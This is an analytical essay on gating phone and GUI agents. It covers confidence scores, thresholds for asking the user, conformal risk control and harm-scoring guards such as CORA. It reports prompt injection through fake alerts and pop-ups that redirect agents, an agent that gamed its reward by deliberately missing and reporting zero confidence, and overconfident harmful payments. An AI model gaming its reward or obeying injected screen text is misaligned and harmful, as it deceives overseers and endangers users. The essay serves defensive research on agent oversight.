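A stated percentage is easier to read than a weighted entropy, if training can make it accurate. HyperClick, from a team at the phone maker Xiaomi, trains an agent to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each click. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, describe how. The agent makes eight attempts at the same request, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

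R = format + hit + 1 − (confidence − target)²

The format term is 1 if the reply has the right layout, and the hit term is 1 if the click lands inside the button. The target confidence is 1 at the button's centre, falls gradually towards its edges, and is 0 outside it. A click in the centre with a confidence of 0.9 earns 2.99. A miss earns 1.19 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.99 with a confidence of 0.1. The agent earns the most by hitting the button, but if it misses, it earns more by reporting low confidence.

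All three reward terms matter. When the team used the confidence term alone, the agent learned to miss and report a confidence of 0, which earns the full reward every time. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 dropped to 2.1%. With all three terms, accuracy reached 93.7%, compared with 92.3% when training left out confidence.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent had a calibration error of 0.249. Three models without this training had errors between 0.481 and 0.631, all from overconfidence. Training also made the agent more accurate, which might explain more than half of the improvement. HyperClick starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got 26.8% of these clicks right, and training raised that to 48.2%. Even if the model had kept stating the same inflated confidence, that 21-point gain could have lowered its calibration error by up to 21 points, and the actual drop was 38. An average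 error of 25 points is still large for a gate.

An agent that learned the graded target perfectly would give some good taps a very low score. Halfway along a button's edge, just inside it, the target is about 0.14, although a tap there works as well as one in the centre. Zhang, Fu and colleagues say they don't intend the number as an absolute probability. They also tried a simple target of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, which rewards an agent for stating its actual chance of hitting the button. They preferred the graded version because it gave higher accuracy, 93.7% against 92.7%. For a gate, a more accurate confidence score could easily justify losing that one percentage point.

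HyperClick solves one problem with OS-Kairos because HyperClick's labels are the positions of buttons on screenshots, which don't change with the agent being trained. A developer who changes the agent has to repeat the training but not the labelling. However, the method only covers clicks, and a phone agent can click the button it intended to when it should have chosen another.

### Does the best score for one model work for another?

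PACE and HyperClick each did well in tests by their own developers, but a developer choosing a score needs to know whether such results carry over to other models. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, built the ARGUS benchmark to test this. They tested 27 scoring methods on all sixteen combinations of four open models and four datasets. They also tested eight of the methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same datasets. The other 19 needed token probabilities or internal states that the commercial services don't provide.

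For the open models, methods based on internal states were the most dependable. The best of them had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations, with a value never below 0.76. The AUROC of the best stated score ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. Sampling did reasonably well in most cases, but with the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on ScreenSpot-Pro, the best sampling method got 0.505, no better than chance. This may be because the model repeats its clicks whether they are right or wrong.

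To see how well these results generalize, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC in each combination of model and dataset and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average across the 120 pairs of combinations with open models was 0.705. The highest correlation, 0.969, was between two datasets with the same model. Between an open model and the commercial ones, the average was 0.08, and individual values ranged from −0.76 to 0.88.

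The two averages are not quite comparable. The first covers 27 methods and four open models, while the second covers the eight shared methods and compares the commercial models with just one open model. Small differences in AUROC can easily change the ranking of eight methods, and these eight don't include the methods that did best on open models. But the rankings also correlated only weakly from one commercial combination to another, at 0.127 on average. I see no good reason to choose a score for a commercial model from results on an open one, and testing eight methods on the commercial model itself is not much work.

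On the commercial models, stated percentages had the highest AUROC in six of the twelve combinations, but their performance varied widely by model. Gemini's reached 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2 and 0.880 on OSWorld-G, a set of desktop tasks. The best of Claude's stated scores had AUROCs of 0.648 and 0.549 on the same sets. Gemini's ScreenSpot-V2 result is odd, though, because the model got only 44.7% of clicks right there, while all four open models got at least 87%. Many of its misses may have had a simple common cause, such as a mix-up over coordinates, that made them unusually easy to detect.

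ARGUS also shows that a developer has to choose what the score is for. On the open models, the method that best detected misses also best ranked how far off they were in only 2 of 16 combinations. Internal-state methods ranked clicks well, but on the OSWorld-G combinations with low accuracy, several had calibration errors above 0.40 even after correction. Like score A, they would need a threshold set by testing.

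All of these results are for single clicks, and three of the four datasets consist of desktop screens. Phone screens have fewer buttons, and each takes up more of the screen, so a phone agent's errors may more often be taps on a plausible but wrong element. The ARGUS results don't show whether internal states would reveal those errors as well.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

The clearest evidence that agents are overconfident about whole tasks comes from coding rather than phone use. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks, then asked each model to estimate the chance that its solution was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, and it solved 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex averaged 73% and solved 35%, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% and solved 27%.

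The estimates were also poor at ranking successes above failures, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The models did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, when they made the estimate before starting work, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible finished solution may make a model overconfident. Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of tasks, by about the same amount whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. A gate that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly every task.

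Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The new prompt lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad solutions, so it did not improve the ranking. Rescaling the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01. This is the change from score A to score B, which does not help the gate separate wrong solutions from correct ones. With the bug-finding prompt, Claude's estimates fell more for failed solutions, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this could also be chance.

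Lin and colleagues tested four models on agent tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. They also show that multiplying step scores can give the wrong chance of finishing even when each score is right. If two steps each succeed half the time, and both succeed whenever the user is logged in and fail otherwise, the product is 25% but the real chance is 50%.

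There is little evidence from phones about simply asking the model for a confidence score. In the OS-Kairos test, Cheng and colleagues prompted several models to give a score with each action. GPT-4o's task completion rose from 39.13% without a score to 46.58% with one. Wu and colleagues, who repeat these results, conclude that prompting doesn't work because the models lack awareness of their own limits. The results for other models are too uneven to support that conclusion. GLM-4V-Plus rose from 4.35% to 47.83% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 0% to 25.47%, while OS-Atlas-Pro-7B fell from 14.29% to 9.94%.

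These figures also leave out the number of handovers. In tests of OS-Kairos itself, whenever the agent asked for help, the recorded correct action replaced its own. If the same rule applied here, a model could raise its task success just by asking often, and GLM-4V-Plus may have done so. Cheng and colleagues report the share of correct handover decisions for only one prompted model, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, at 0.00%. Never asking for help would have given 71.40%, so the model probably produced no confidence scores that the test could read.

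## Setting the threshold for asking

A developer can set the gate's threshold by deciding how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one error, then calculating the threshold from that ratio. Alternatively, the developer can decide how much harm is acceptable and use labelled steps to find a threshold that keeps harm within that limit.

### Weighing an error against an interruption

Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of an interruption, and h the probability that the person, once asked, corrects a wrong action. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user always pays c, and an error gets through only when the agent was wrong and the person missed it. That makes the expected cost c + (1 − p)(1 − h)L. Asking is cheaper when c < (1 − p)hL, or

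p < 1 − c/(hL)

The rule assumes that the person never changes a correct action to a wrong one. If the unit of loss is one interruption, c is 1, and the thresholds are as follows.

| Loss from an error (L) | Threshold if the person corrects every error (h = 1) | Threshold if the person corrects half (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The agent should ask a less careful person fewer questions, because each question prevents fewer errors. For a step with L = 20, p = 0.92 and c = 1, the expected loss is 1.6 if the agent acts alone, 1 if it asks someone who corrects every error (h = 1), and 1.8 if it asks someone who corrects half (h = 0.5). With the second person, the agent should act alone, although the user is worse off than with a careful checker. If hL is less than c, the agent should never ask. The value of h has to be measured,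 and h = 1 is the best case.

L also depends on how well the agent recovers from errors. Suppose a failed task is as bad as 20 interruptions, and an error the agent repairs is as bad as one. If the agent repairs four in five of its errors, the average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.79. This reduction does not apply to payments.

A person or model that takes over may also replace a right action with a wrong one. If this happens with probability s, asking is better than acting alone when p < (h − c/L)/(h + s). If the helper is right with probability q regardless of what the agent proposed, then h = q and s = 1 − q, so the rule becomes p < q − c/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives this threshold for a small model that can call a larger one. It also adds a term for the cost of the small model's remaining steps, which makes calling for help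 more attractive early in a task.

With such a helper, the threshold approaches q as errors become more serious, and never reaches 1. GPT-4o got 86.74% of steps right when it guided OS-Atlas-Pro-7B. If GPT-4o were equally reliable at every step, asking it would be worthwhile only when the agent's own chance of being right was below about 0.87, even if an error would be disastrous.

### Chow's reject rule and Horvitz's mixed-initiative interfaces

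The cost rule goes back to work on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed systems that may refuse to classify a doubtful pattern. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects a pattern when its most likely class has a probability below 1 − t, where t depends on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. For a phone agent, t is c/(hL). If the probabilities are right, no other rule rejects fewer patterns at the same error rate.

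Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Patterns exactly at the threshold have an error probability of t, so a small change in the threshold adds or removes errors at a known rate. Suppose a developer lowers a phone agent's confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, and the agent then acts alone on another 8% of steps. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, those steps have error probabilities between 5% and 10%, which adds 0.4 to 0.8 expected errors per 100 steps. The developer can calculate this without labelling any steps.

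*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that offers help uninvited. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking. The value of each option depends on whether the user wants the appointment, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

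In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 if they want it and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 if they want it and 1 if not. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 0.40, ask when it is between 0.40 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. A phone agent has already received a request, so doing nothing is rarely sensible and only the upper threshold matters.

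The values change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut users could set the values themselves or just set the two thresholds. Choosing a threshold directly still implies a judgment about how bad an error is compared with escalating. The 0.8 threshold in Coati's accurate mode implies that an error is five times as bad as a call to its slower model, assuming that the score is a true probability and that the slower model fixes every error without changing any correct actions.

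### Turning a score into a probability

A developer can estimate how likely an action is to be right at each confidence score by running the agent on labelled steps that it did not see in training and counting how often its actions were right at that score. The score itself is not a probability, so 4 out of 5 does not mean a 0.8 chance of being right. The results below are invented, and the last column assumes h = 1.

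| Score | Steps | Right | Estimated p | Act alone if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 576 | 0.96 | 25 interruptions |
| 4 | 150 | 129 | 0.86 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 70 | 14 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

At L = 5, the agent should act alone on scores of 4 and 5. Over these 1,000 steps, it would ask 250 times and make 45 errors, for a total loss equal to 475 interruptions. Acting alone only on a 5 would raise the total to 520. At L = 20, acting alone only on a 5 is better, with a total of 880 against 1,150. At L = 1,000, the agent should ask at every step, even those scored 5. A finer score might pick out some safer steps among the 600 scored 5, which the five-point scale can't distinguish.

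The labels must record whether the action was right, not how GPT-4o graded it.

The estimated error rate is also uncertain. With 24 errors in 600 steps, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Then p would be 0.944, and at L = 20 the agent should ask on a score of 5. Acting on the wrong estimate would be only slightly worse than asking, by the equivalent of 0.12 interruptions per step. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in an estimated probability causes a loss only if a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value, and that the loss is then at most proportional to the size of the error.

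This method requires much more data when errors are more serious. A developer needs 59 steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.95, and about 3,000 to show that it is at least 0.999. The OS-Kairos recordings include only 1,054 test screens, so even a perfect record on them wouldn't justify acting alone at L = 1,000.

Steady overconfidence effectively lowers the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the cost rule for language-model agents, with h = 1, and also considers an agent whose estimates are all off by the same amount. If an agent overstates p by 0.05 and its threshold is 0.95, it asks only when the true p is below 0.90. Counting outcomes corrects this error, but it can hide differences between steps with the same score. A 5 on a scroll may be more reliable than a 5 on typed text.

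*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. A phone agent's developer could similarly set separate thresholds for taps, typing and scrolls, if there are enough labelled steps of each.

### A budget for harmful steps

Few people could say whether a message to the wrong person is as bad as 20 interruptions or 200. Conformal risk control avoids this question by starting with a limit on average harm and using labelled steps to find the loosest threshold that stays within it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that the method works for any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The limit holds even if the score is poorly calibrated, but a bad score leads to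 more questions.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied it to a phone agent with a score for harm risk, the chance that an action does damage if carried out. Low scores are good here, so the agent acts when the score is at or below the threshold. With n labelled steps and a budget α, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful steps on the execute side + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

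With 999 labelled steps and a budget of 1%, the left side is the number of harmful steps on the execute side plus one, divided by 1,000. It stays within 0.01 as long as that number is no more than nine. The developer therefore sorts the 999 steps from lowest to highest risk score, counts the harmful ones in that order, and puts the threshold just below the score of the tenth harmful step.

The extra 1 stands for the next step, which has no label yet. The formula assumes the worst, that this step is harmful and that the agent carries it out. There are then at most ten such steps in 1,000. If the next step is like the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is both harmful and executed is at most 1%. (Leaving out a different step could move the threshold slightly. The proof deals with this by using the fact that a stricter threshold never adds harm.)

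The extra 1 also sets a minimum sample size. With fewer than 99 labelled steps, no threshold can meet a 1% budget, even if none of the steps is harmful. A 0.1% budget needs at least 999 steps, with no harmful ones on the execute side.

### What a 1% budget allows

The budget limits harmful executed steps as a share of all steps, including those where the agent stopped. A 1% budget therefore allows an average of up to ten harmful actions per 1,000 steps. Ten would be 1% of the agent's actions if it executed all 1,000 steps, 2% if it executed 500, and 10% if it executed only 100. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula doesn't guarantee that.

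Over a ten-step task, a 1% budget allows an expected 0.1 harmful steps. These could be spread across up to one task in ten, or concentrated in fewer tasks with several harmful steps each. An average doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also counts every harmful step equally, so an unwanted settings change uses as much of the budget as the loss of a month's rent, unless the developer assigns them different losses.

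Two of Feng and colleagues' tests used the same threshold, a 5% budget and 1,075 steps. In one, the agent executed 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful and executed. That is about 2.7% of the executed steps, well within the budget. In the other, the agent executed 93.30% of the steps, and 5.67% of all steps were harmful and executed, which is over the budget. The second test's figures may be higher because they include actions that the threshold stopped but CORA's second model then released. If so, about 35 of the 36 released actions were harmful. The guarantee covers only what the threshold lets through, so a developer who adds a way around the threshold has to measure the harm again.

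### A limit on errors among executed taps

A user who wants to know how far to trust the agent's own actions needs a limit on errors as a share of executed steps. This limit is harder to guarantee because a stricter threshold can raise that share. In the ten-step example from the previous section, 17% of the executed steps were wrong when the agent ran the six it was most confident about, and 25% when it ran only the top four. The stricter threshold removed two correct actions and kept the wrong one.

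The usual conformal formula can fail badly for a measure that goes up and down like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a looser guarantee, with a margin that depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. With a 5% limit and 999 examples, if the threshold moves by an average of up to five places in the ranking, the margin is just under one percentage point, so the guaranteed limit is about 6%.

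*SafeGround*, published in February 2026, takes another approach for taps. For each possible threshold, it counts the taps the agent would execute and how many of them are wrong. From those counts, it calculates the highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence. This rate is 10.2% for 5 wrong taps out of 100 and about 6.3% for 50 out of 1,000. SafeGround uses the loosest threshold that keeps this rate within the user's limit. If no threshold does, it reports that the limit cannot be met.

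Its developers tested six models on the desktop screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, with limits of 34%, 38%, 42%, 46% and 50%.

| Model | Wrong taps without a gate | AUROC of the score | Lowest of the five limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 47.6% | 0.75 | 34% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 54.6% | 0.81 | 34% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 58.4% | 0.80 | 34% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 54.3% | 0.78 | 34% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 59.2% | 0.82 | 34% |
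| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 0.63 | 46% |

GTA1-7B had fewer wrong taps than four of the other models, but it couldn't meet any error limit below 46% because its score ranks taps only somewhat better than random. With a random ranking, about 53% of its executed taps would be wrong at any threshold. With its actual score, some wrong taps still rank among the most trusted, so no threshold can remove them without also removing most of the right ones. GUI-Actor-2VL-7B made the most errors of all, but its score separated wrong taps from right ones better, so it could meet a 34% limit.

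A small labelled sample can also make a strict error limit impossible to meet. In these tests SafeGround set its threshold on a fifth of the data, or about 316 taps. If half of them were right and the score ranked every right tap above every wrong one, the agent could execute 158 taps without an error. The highest plausible error rate would still be 1.9%, so the agent could not meet a 1% limit.

A gate that lets through one wrong tap in three is of no use for payments, but phone agents aren't necessarily stuck at that level. ScreenSpot-Pro is hard, and the models got only 41% to 52% of its taps right. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, EvoCUA-8B got 91% right, which leaves far fewer errors to remove.

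SafeGround's 95% guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The proof holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the procedure tries every score in the labelled sample as a threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes. This creates more chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck. A safer procedure would start from the strictest threshold and stop at the first failure, although this could make more error limits unattainable. The developers repeated their test on 100 random splits of the data and found average error rates below the limit. That is reassuring, but the average doesn't show how often individual splits exceeded the limit, which is what a 95% guarantee covers.

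### New apps and related steps

Both guarantees assume that the labelled and future steps are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A new app breaks this assumption. Agents tend to do worse when the same task moves to a different app, and their scores may well become less reliable too. If 5% of future steps come from apps missing from the labelled sample, then in the worst case the agent executes a harmful action at every one of those steps, and the overall rate of harmful actions could reach almost 6% despite a 1% budget.

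Reweighting helps if future use involves the same apps as the labelled sample but in different proportions. Each labelled step gets a weight equal to its app's share of future use divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 799 of 999 labelled steps come from messaging and 200 from shopping, but shopping will make up 60% of use. Each shopping step then has a weight of about 3, and each messaging step about 0.5. The extra 1 in the formula becomes 3, the largest weight, and the developer divides by the sum of the weights plus 3. With a 1% budget, the harmful steps on the execute side can have a total weight of at most about 7. Two shopping steps and two messaging steps reach that limit, whereas the unweighted formula allowed nine harmful steps from any app.

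Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that reweighting preserves the guarantee if the weights are correct and a given screen and action are as likely to be harmful as before. A redesigned shopping app breaks the second condition but keeps the same name and weight. An app with no labelled steps can't get a useful weight. Feng and colleagues weight steps by app and cap extreme weights, but they don't claim that this restores the exact guarantee. The developer can easily keep the method up to date, though, by counting which apps people use, without new labels.

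Errors within a task also tend to be correlated because, as Lin and colleagues note, each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs. An agent that opens the wrong account at the third step may then make harmful changes at the next five. A thousand steps from 100 tasks therefore provide less information than a thousand steps from separate tasks. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a task are right or wrong together, 59 clean steps from six tasks count as only six clean results, and the highest plausible error rate is 39% instead of 5%.

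Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task together when they divide the data into training, calibration and test sets. This stops near-copies of a calibration step from appearing in the test set, but it doesn't make the steps independent.

A developer can limit the risk over a whole task by setting a stricter limit for each step. For example, to keep the chance of any harmful action in a ten-step task below 1%, the developer can limit the chance at each step to 0.1%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that this type of correction, called a Bonferroni correction, is valid however the steps depend on one another, but is stricter than necessary when errors occur together. With 999 labelled steps, the 0.1% limit requires a threshold at which the agent would execute none of the harmful ones.

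The other option is to treat the whole task as the unit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that conformal risk control then allows any dependence between the steps of a task, as long as the tasks are exchangeable. The calculation is the same as before, with 999 labelled tasks, of which at most nine contain a harmful executed action. A user would probably prefer this guarantee, but it requires many more labels. At five steps per task, the developer would need to label about 5,000 steps, roughly the size of the OS-Kairos dataset.

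After choosing a threshold on recorded tasks, the developer should run the agent with that threshold on live phones and count the harmful tasks again. A stricter threshold stops more actions in a recording without changing the remaining screens, but on a live phone every handover can change the screens that follow.

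## Harmful actions that the agent is sure about

A confidence gate stops an agent when it is likely to be wrong, but the agent can be confident about some of the most harmful actions. Suppose the agent shopping for headphones under $50 missed the price filter and put a $79 pair in the cart. A banner then covered the page, and the agent gave a tap on Back a score of only 0.55. A few screens later, at checkout, the Pay button is easy to identify, so the agent gives a tap on it a score of 0.98. With a threshold of 0.9, the gate stops the tap on Back, which would take a second to undo, and lets the payment through.

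To tell these cases apart, the agent also needs a score for harm risk.

| | The agent is sure | The agent is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| High harm risk | Tap "Pay" with the wrong headphones in the cart | Send bank details to one of two contacts called Alex |
| Low harm risk | Tap the search bar | Tap "Back" to get rid of a banner |

A confidence gate lets the agent take both actions in the left column and stops both in the right column. A gate based on the risk of harm allows the actions in the bottom row and stops those in the top row. The two gates give the same result only for the search bar, which both allow, and the bank details, which both stop.

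The previous section's rule, which sets a higher confidence threshold for worse errors, solves part of this problem. If a wrong payment is as bad as 1,000 interruptions and a wrong tap on Back is as bad as 1.5, the thresholds for acting alone are 0.999 and 0.33, assuming the person corrects every error. The agent then asks before paying and taps Back by itself. But the rule depends on the agent's estimate that it is right, and a fake security alert can convince an agent that a harmful tap is the right one. The request may also be harmful. An agent told to copy someone's private messages can be confident at every step and correct about what the user wants.

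### How CORA scores harm

CORA, which Feng and colleagues published in April 2026, adds a harm score to an existing phone agent without changing the agent.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates.
2. A model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent steps and the proposed action, and gives the action a harm score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone carries out the action.
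4. If the score is higher, a model called the Diagnostician explains the risk, names the type of harm, and chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, make the agent reconsider, or abort.

Feng and colleagues built the Guardian from AutoGLM-Phone-9B, an open phone agent from the Chinese company Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai). They take the list of internal numbers z that the model computes at the end of its input and turn it into a score:

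s = σ(Wz + b)

Training determines W and b, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. This resembles the probes described earlier, except that training also adjusts the underlying model.

The score overstates the probability of harm, partly because training penalised errors on harmful examples three times as heavily as errors on safe ones. If 20% of the training examples that look like a given step are harmful, the score that minimises the penalty is 3 × 0.2 / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 0.43. Half of the 1,588 training examples were also harmful, whereas harmful steps are much rarer on a real phone. The conformal method can deal with inflated scores, and with a 5% harm budget it set the threshold at 0.952. If the score fitted the training data perfectly and 1% of a user's steps were harmful, a step scoring 0.952 would have only about a 6% chance of doing harm, so the threshold would be less reckless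 than it looks.

The Guardian's input includes the proposed action because one screen can contain both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". When Feng and colleagues removed the action from the input and recalibrated the threshold, harmful executed steps rose only from 2.42% to 2.70% of all steps, and the agent executed about as many steps as before. The Guardian's output seems to depend mostly on the goal and the screen.

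Freezing the user's goal made a much bigger difference. CORA stores the user's request in a separate field once any questions about it are settled, and treats all text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. In one example, the user wants the cheapest daytime flight from Paris to Malmö, and the screen shows a message that the user's account is in danger, with a link to "customer service". The Guardian checks a tap on that link against the flight request. At a threshold of 0.7, freezing the goal cut harmful executed steps from 5.58% to 1.30% of all steps.

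This protection can still fail, because the Guardian and the Diagnostician read the hostile text and only their instructions and training keep them from following it. The rule is also awkward for a request such as "do what Anna's email says", where the user wants the agent to act on text from the screen.

The Diagnostician starts from the same AutoGLM model and learned from 502 examples. Feng and colleagues count the right response as aborting for a harmful request, confirming for a hostile message, and reconsidering for the agent's own mistake. These categories don't always suit the user. In one of their showcase examples, the agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, and CORA asks the user to confirm. The example is categorized as a mistake, so by their scoring CORA should have made the agent reconsider, but most people would rather review the purchase first.

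The extra models add little delay overall. The average step took 21.37 seconds with CORA and 20.52 without it, but a step where CORA intervened took 34.13 seconds.

### Results on harmful and ordinary tasks

To test CORA, Feng and colleagues wrote the Phone-Harm benchmark. It has 150 harmful tasks across 29 apps, with 50 tasks of each of three types. In misuse tasks, the user asks for something harmful, most often the theft of private data. In injection tasks, a banner, pop-up or message is meant to redirect the agent. In misbehaviour tasks, the request is innocent but the agent makes a damaging mistake. Another 150 tasks in the same apps have no harmful steps. People labelled each step using only what was visible at that moment. A Qwen-3 model did the judging in the tests, and the paper says its judgements agreed closely with human labels but gives no figure.

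The table below shows the results on the harmful tasks. The paper defines "goal achievement", the middle column, as the share of steps executed, so it does not measure task completion.

| System | Harmful steps executed, out of all steps | Steps executed | Steps stopped for an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84% | 43.33% | 7.69% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.55% | 7.69% |
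| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% | 1.58% |
| AutoGLM with a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% | 3.85% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% | 46.15% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 3.85% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 19.23% |

CORA had a higher harm rate than AutoGLM alone, 4.37% against 3.58%. Feng and colleagues argue that CORA offers a better trade-off because it executed far more steps, and they report a lower harm rate among executed steps, 5.34% against 6.42%.

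That argument rests on inconsistent numbers. A gate only stops actions, so it can't by itself raise the share of executed steps from 44% to 80%. Executed and stopped steps should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 46% for AutoGLM on its own, compared with 99% for CORA. For GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the keyword rules, the paper reports a lower harm rate among executed steps than among all steps, which is impossible under its definitions. Six of the eight figures in the middle column are also exact fractions of 99 (79/99 for CORA and 44/99 for AutoGLM), so that column may count some kind of case rather than steps. Until these inconsistencies are explained, the table is weak evidence that CORA beats the alternatives.

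The results on ordinary tasks are more encouraging. CORA stopped only 0.42% of steps, or about one step in every 24 ten-step tasks. These tasks contain no harmful steps, so the harm rate was zero for every system, and the paper counts the agents without a gate as never stopping. A separate test measured task completion on 20 harmless AndroidWorld tasks. AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA, GPT-5 mini completed 11, and UI-TARS-1.5 averaged 4. AutoGLM's two-task gain could easily be chance, but there is no sign that CORA hindered it.

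CORA raised many more false alarms on MobileRisk, an independent set of recorded phone runs. It caught 76% of harmful cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones, while AutoGLM alone caught 44% and flagged 26%. CORA's false alarm rate evidently depends a lot on what the safe cases look like.

Feng and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that were justified. CORA got 66% and the second model acting as critic got 19%. But their other figures imply that about half of CORA's test cases were harmful and only about 5% of the critic's, which greatly reduces the share of the critic's alarms that were justified. If half of the critic's cases had also been harmful, its F1 would be about 41%, and CORA's lead would be 25 points instead of 47.

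### When shipped assistants stop

The assistants available to the public today rely on lists of sensitive actions. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes two kinds of stop. Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, finalise a transaction, sign in or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before sending a message, such as one to a driver, or changing details such as a delivery address.

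Google uses the words "may" and "aims to", and doesn't promise that the stops will always work. It warns that Gemini, a shipped product, could complete a purchase without permission (over-execution) or ask the user to take over a step it can normally do (over-soliciting). Google gives no rates for either error, and calls monitoring by the user the most important protection.

OpenAI's current agents work in browsers and on desktops, but control of phone functions may come later. *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports unreleased code that would let ChatGPT place calls, send texts and read the screen after asking for permission. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that runs a browser on a remote computer. The agent asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment.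 It pauses at sign-in pages so that the user can enter a password the model doesn't see, and asks the user to take over when it gets stuck.

OpenAI gives more detailed rules to developers who build their own agents on its models. Only the user may complete a password change or bypass a browser's safety warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes sharing settings, installs new software, sends a message, confirms a payment or takes an action involving medical care. For other actions, including logging in to a site the user named, uploading files and accepting browser permission prompts, permission in the original request can be enough. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, so the agent must ask before it types.

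The reasoning behind such lists goes back at least to OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator. The *Operator System Card* sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Neither criterion depends on how sure the agent is.

Zhipu's *Open-AutoGLM*, a free framework for running AutoGLM on a phone, has an action called "Take_over", which the model can choose at a login page or a captcha (a test meant to keep out bots). Developers can also connect a function that asks the user to confirm sensitive operations. The documentation doesn't list these operations, so the model has to recognise them. One signal is a black screenshot, because payment and banking apps often block screen capture. When the agent gets one, it asks the user to take over.

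| Action | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's rules for developers | *Open-AutoGLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | User takes control | Confirm | User takes over if the screen blocks screenshots |
| Login | User takes control | Permission in the request can be enough | User takes over |
| Sending a message | Confirm | Confirm | Not specified |
| Deleting data | Not specified | Confirm | Not specified |
| Confidence score | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

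None of this documentation mentions a confidence score. The companies could still use one internally, but users can't see it or set a threshold. The evidence that no score is used is stronger for Open-AutoGLM because its code is public. *Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* (2026) traces a step through that code. The model returns a thought and an action, and the software reads the action and carries it out with no scoring step in between. If the software can't read the action, it treats the task as finished.

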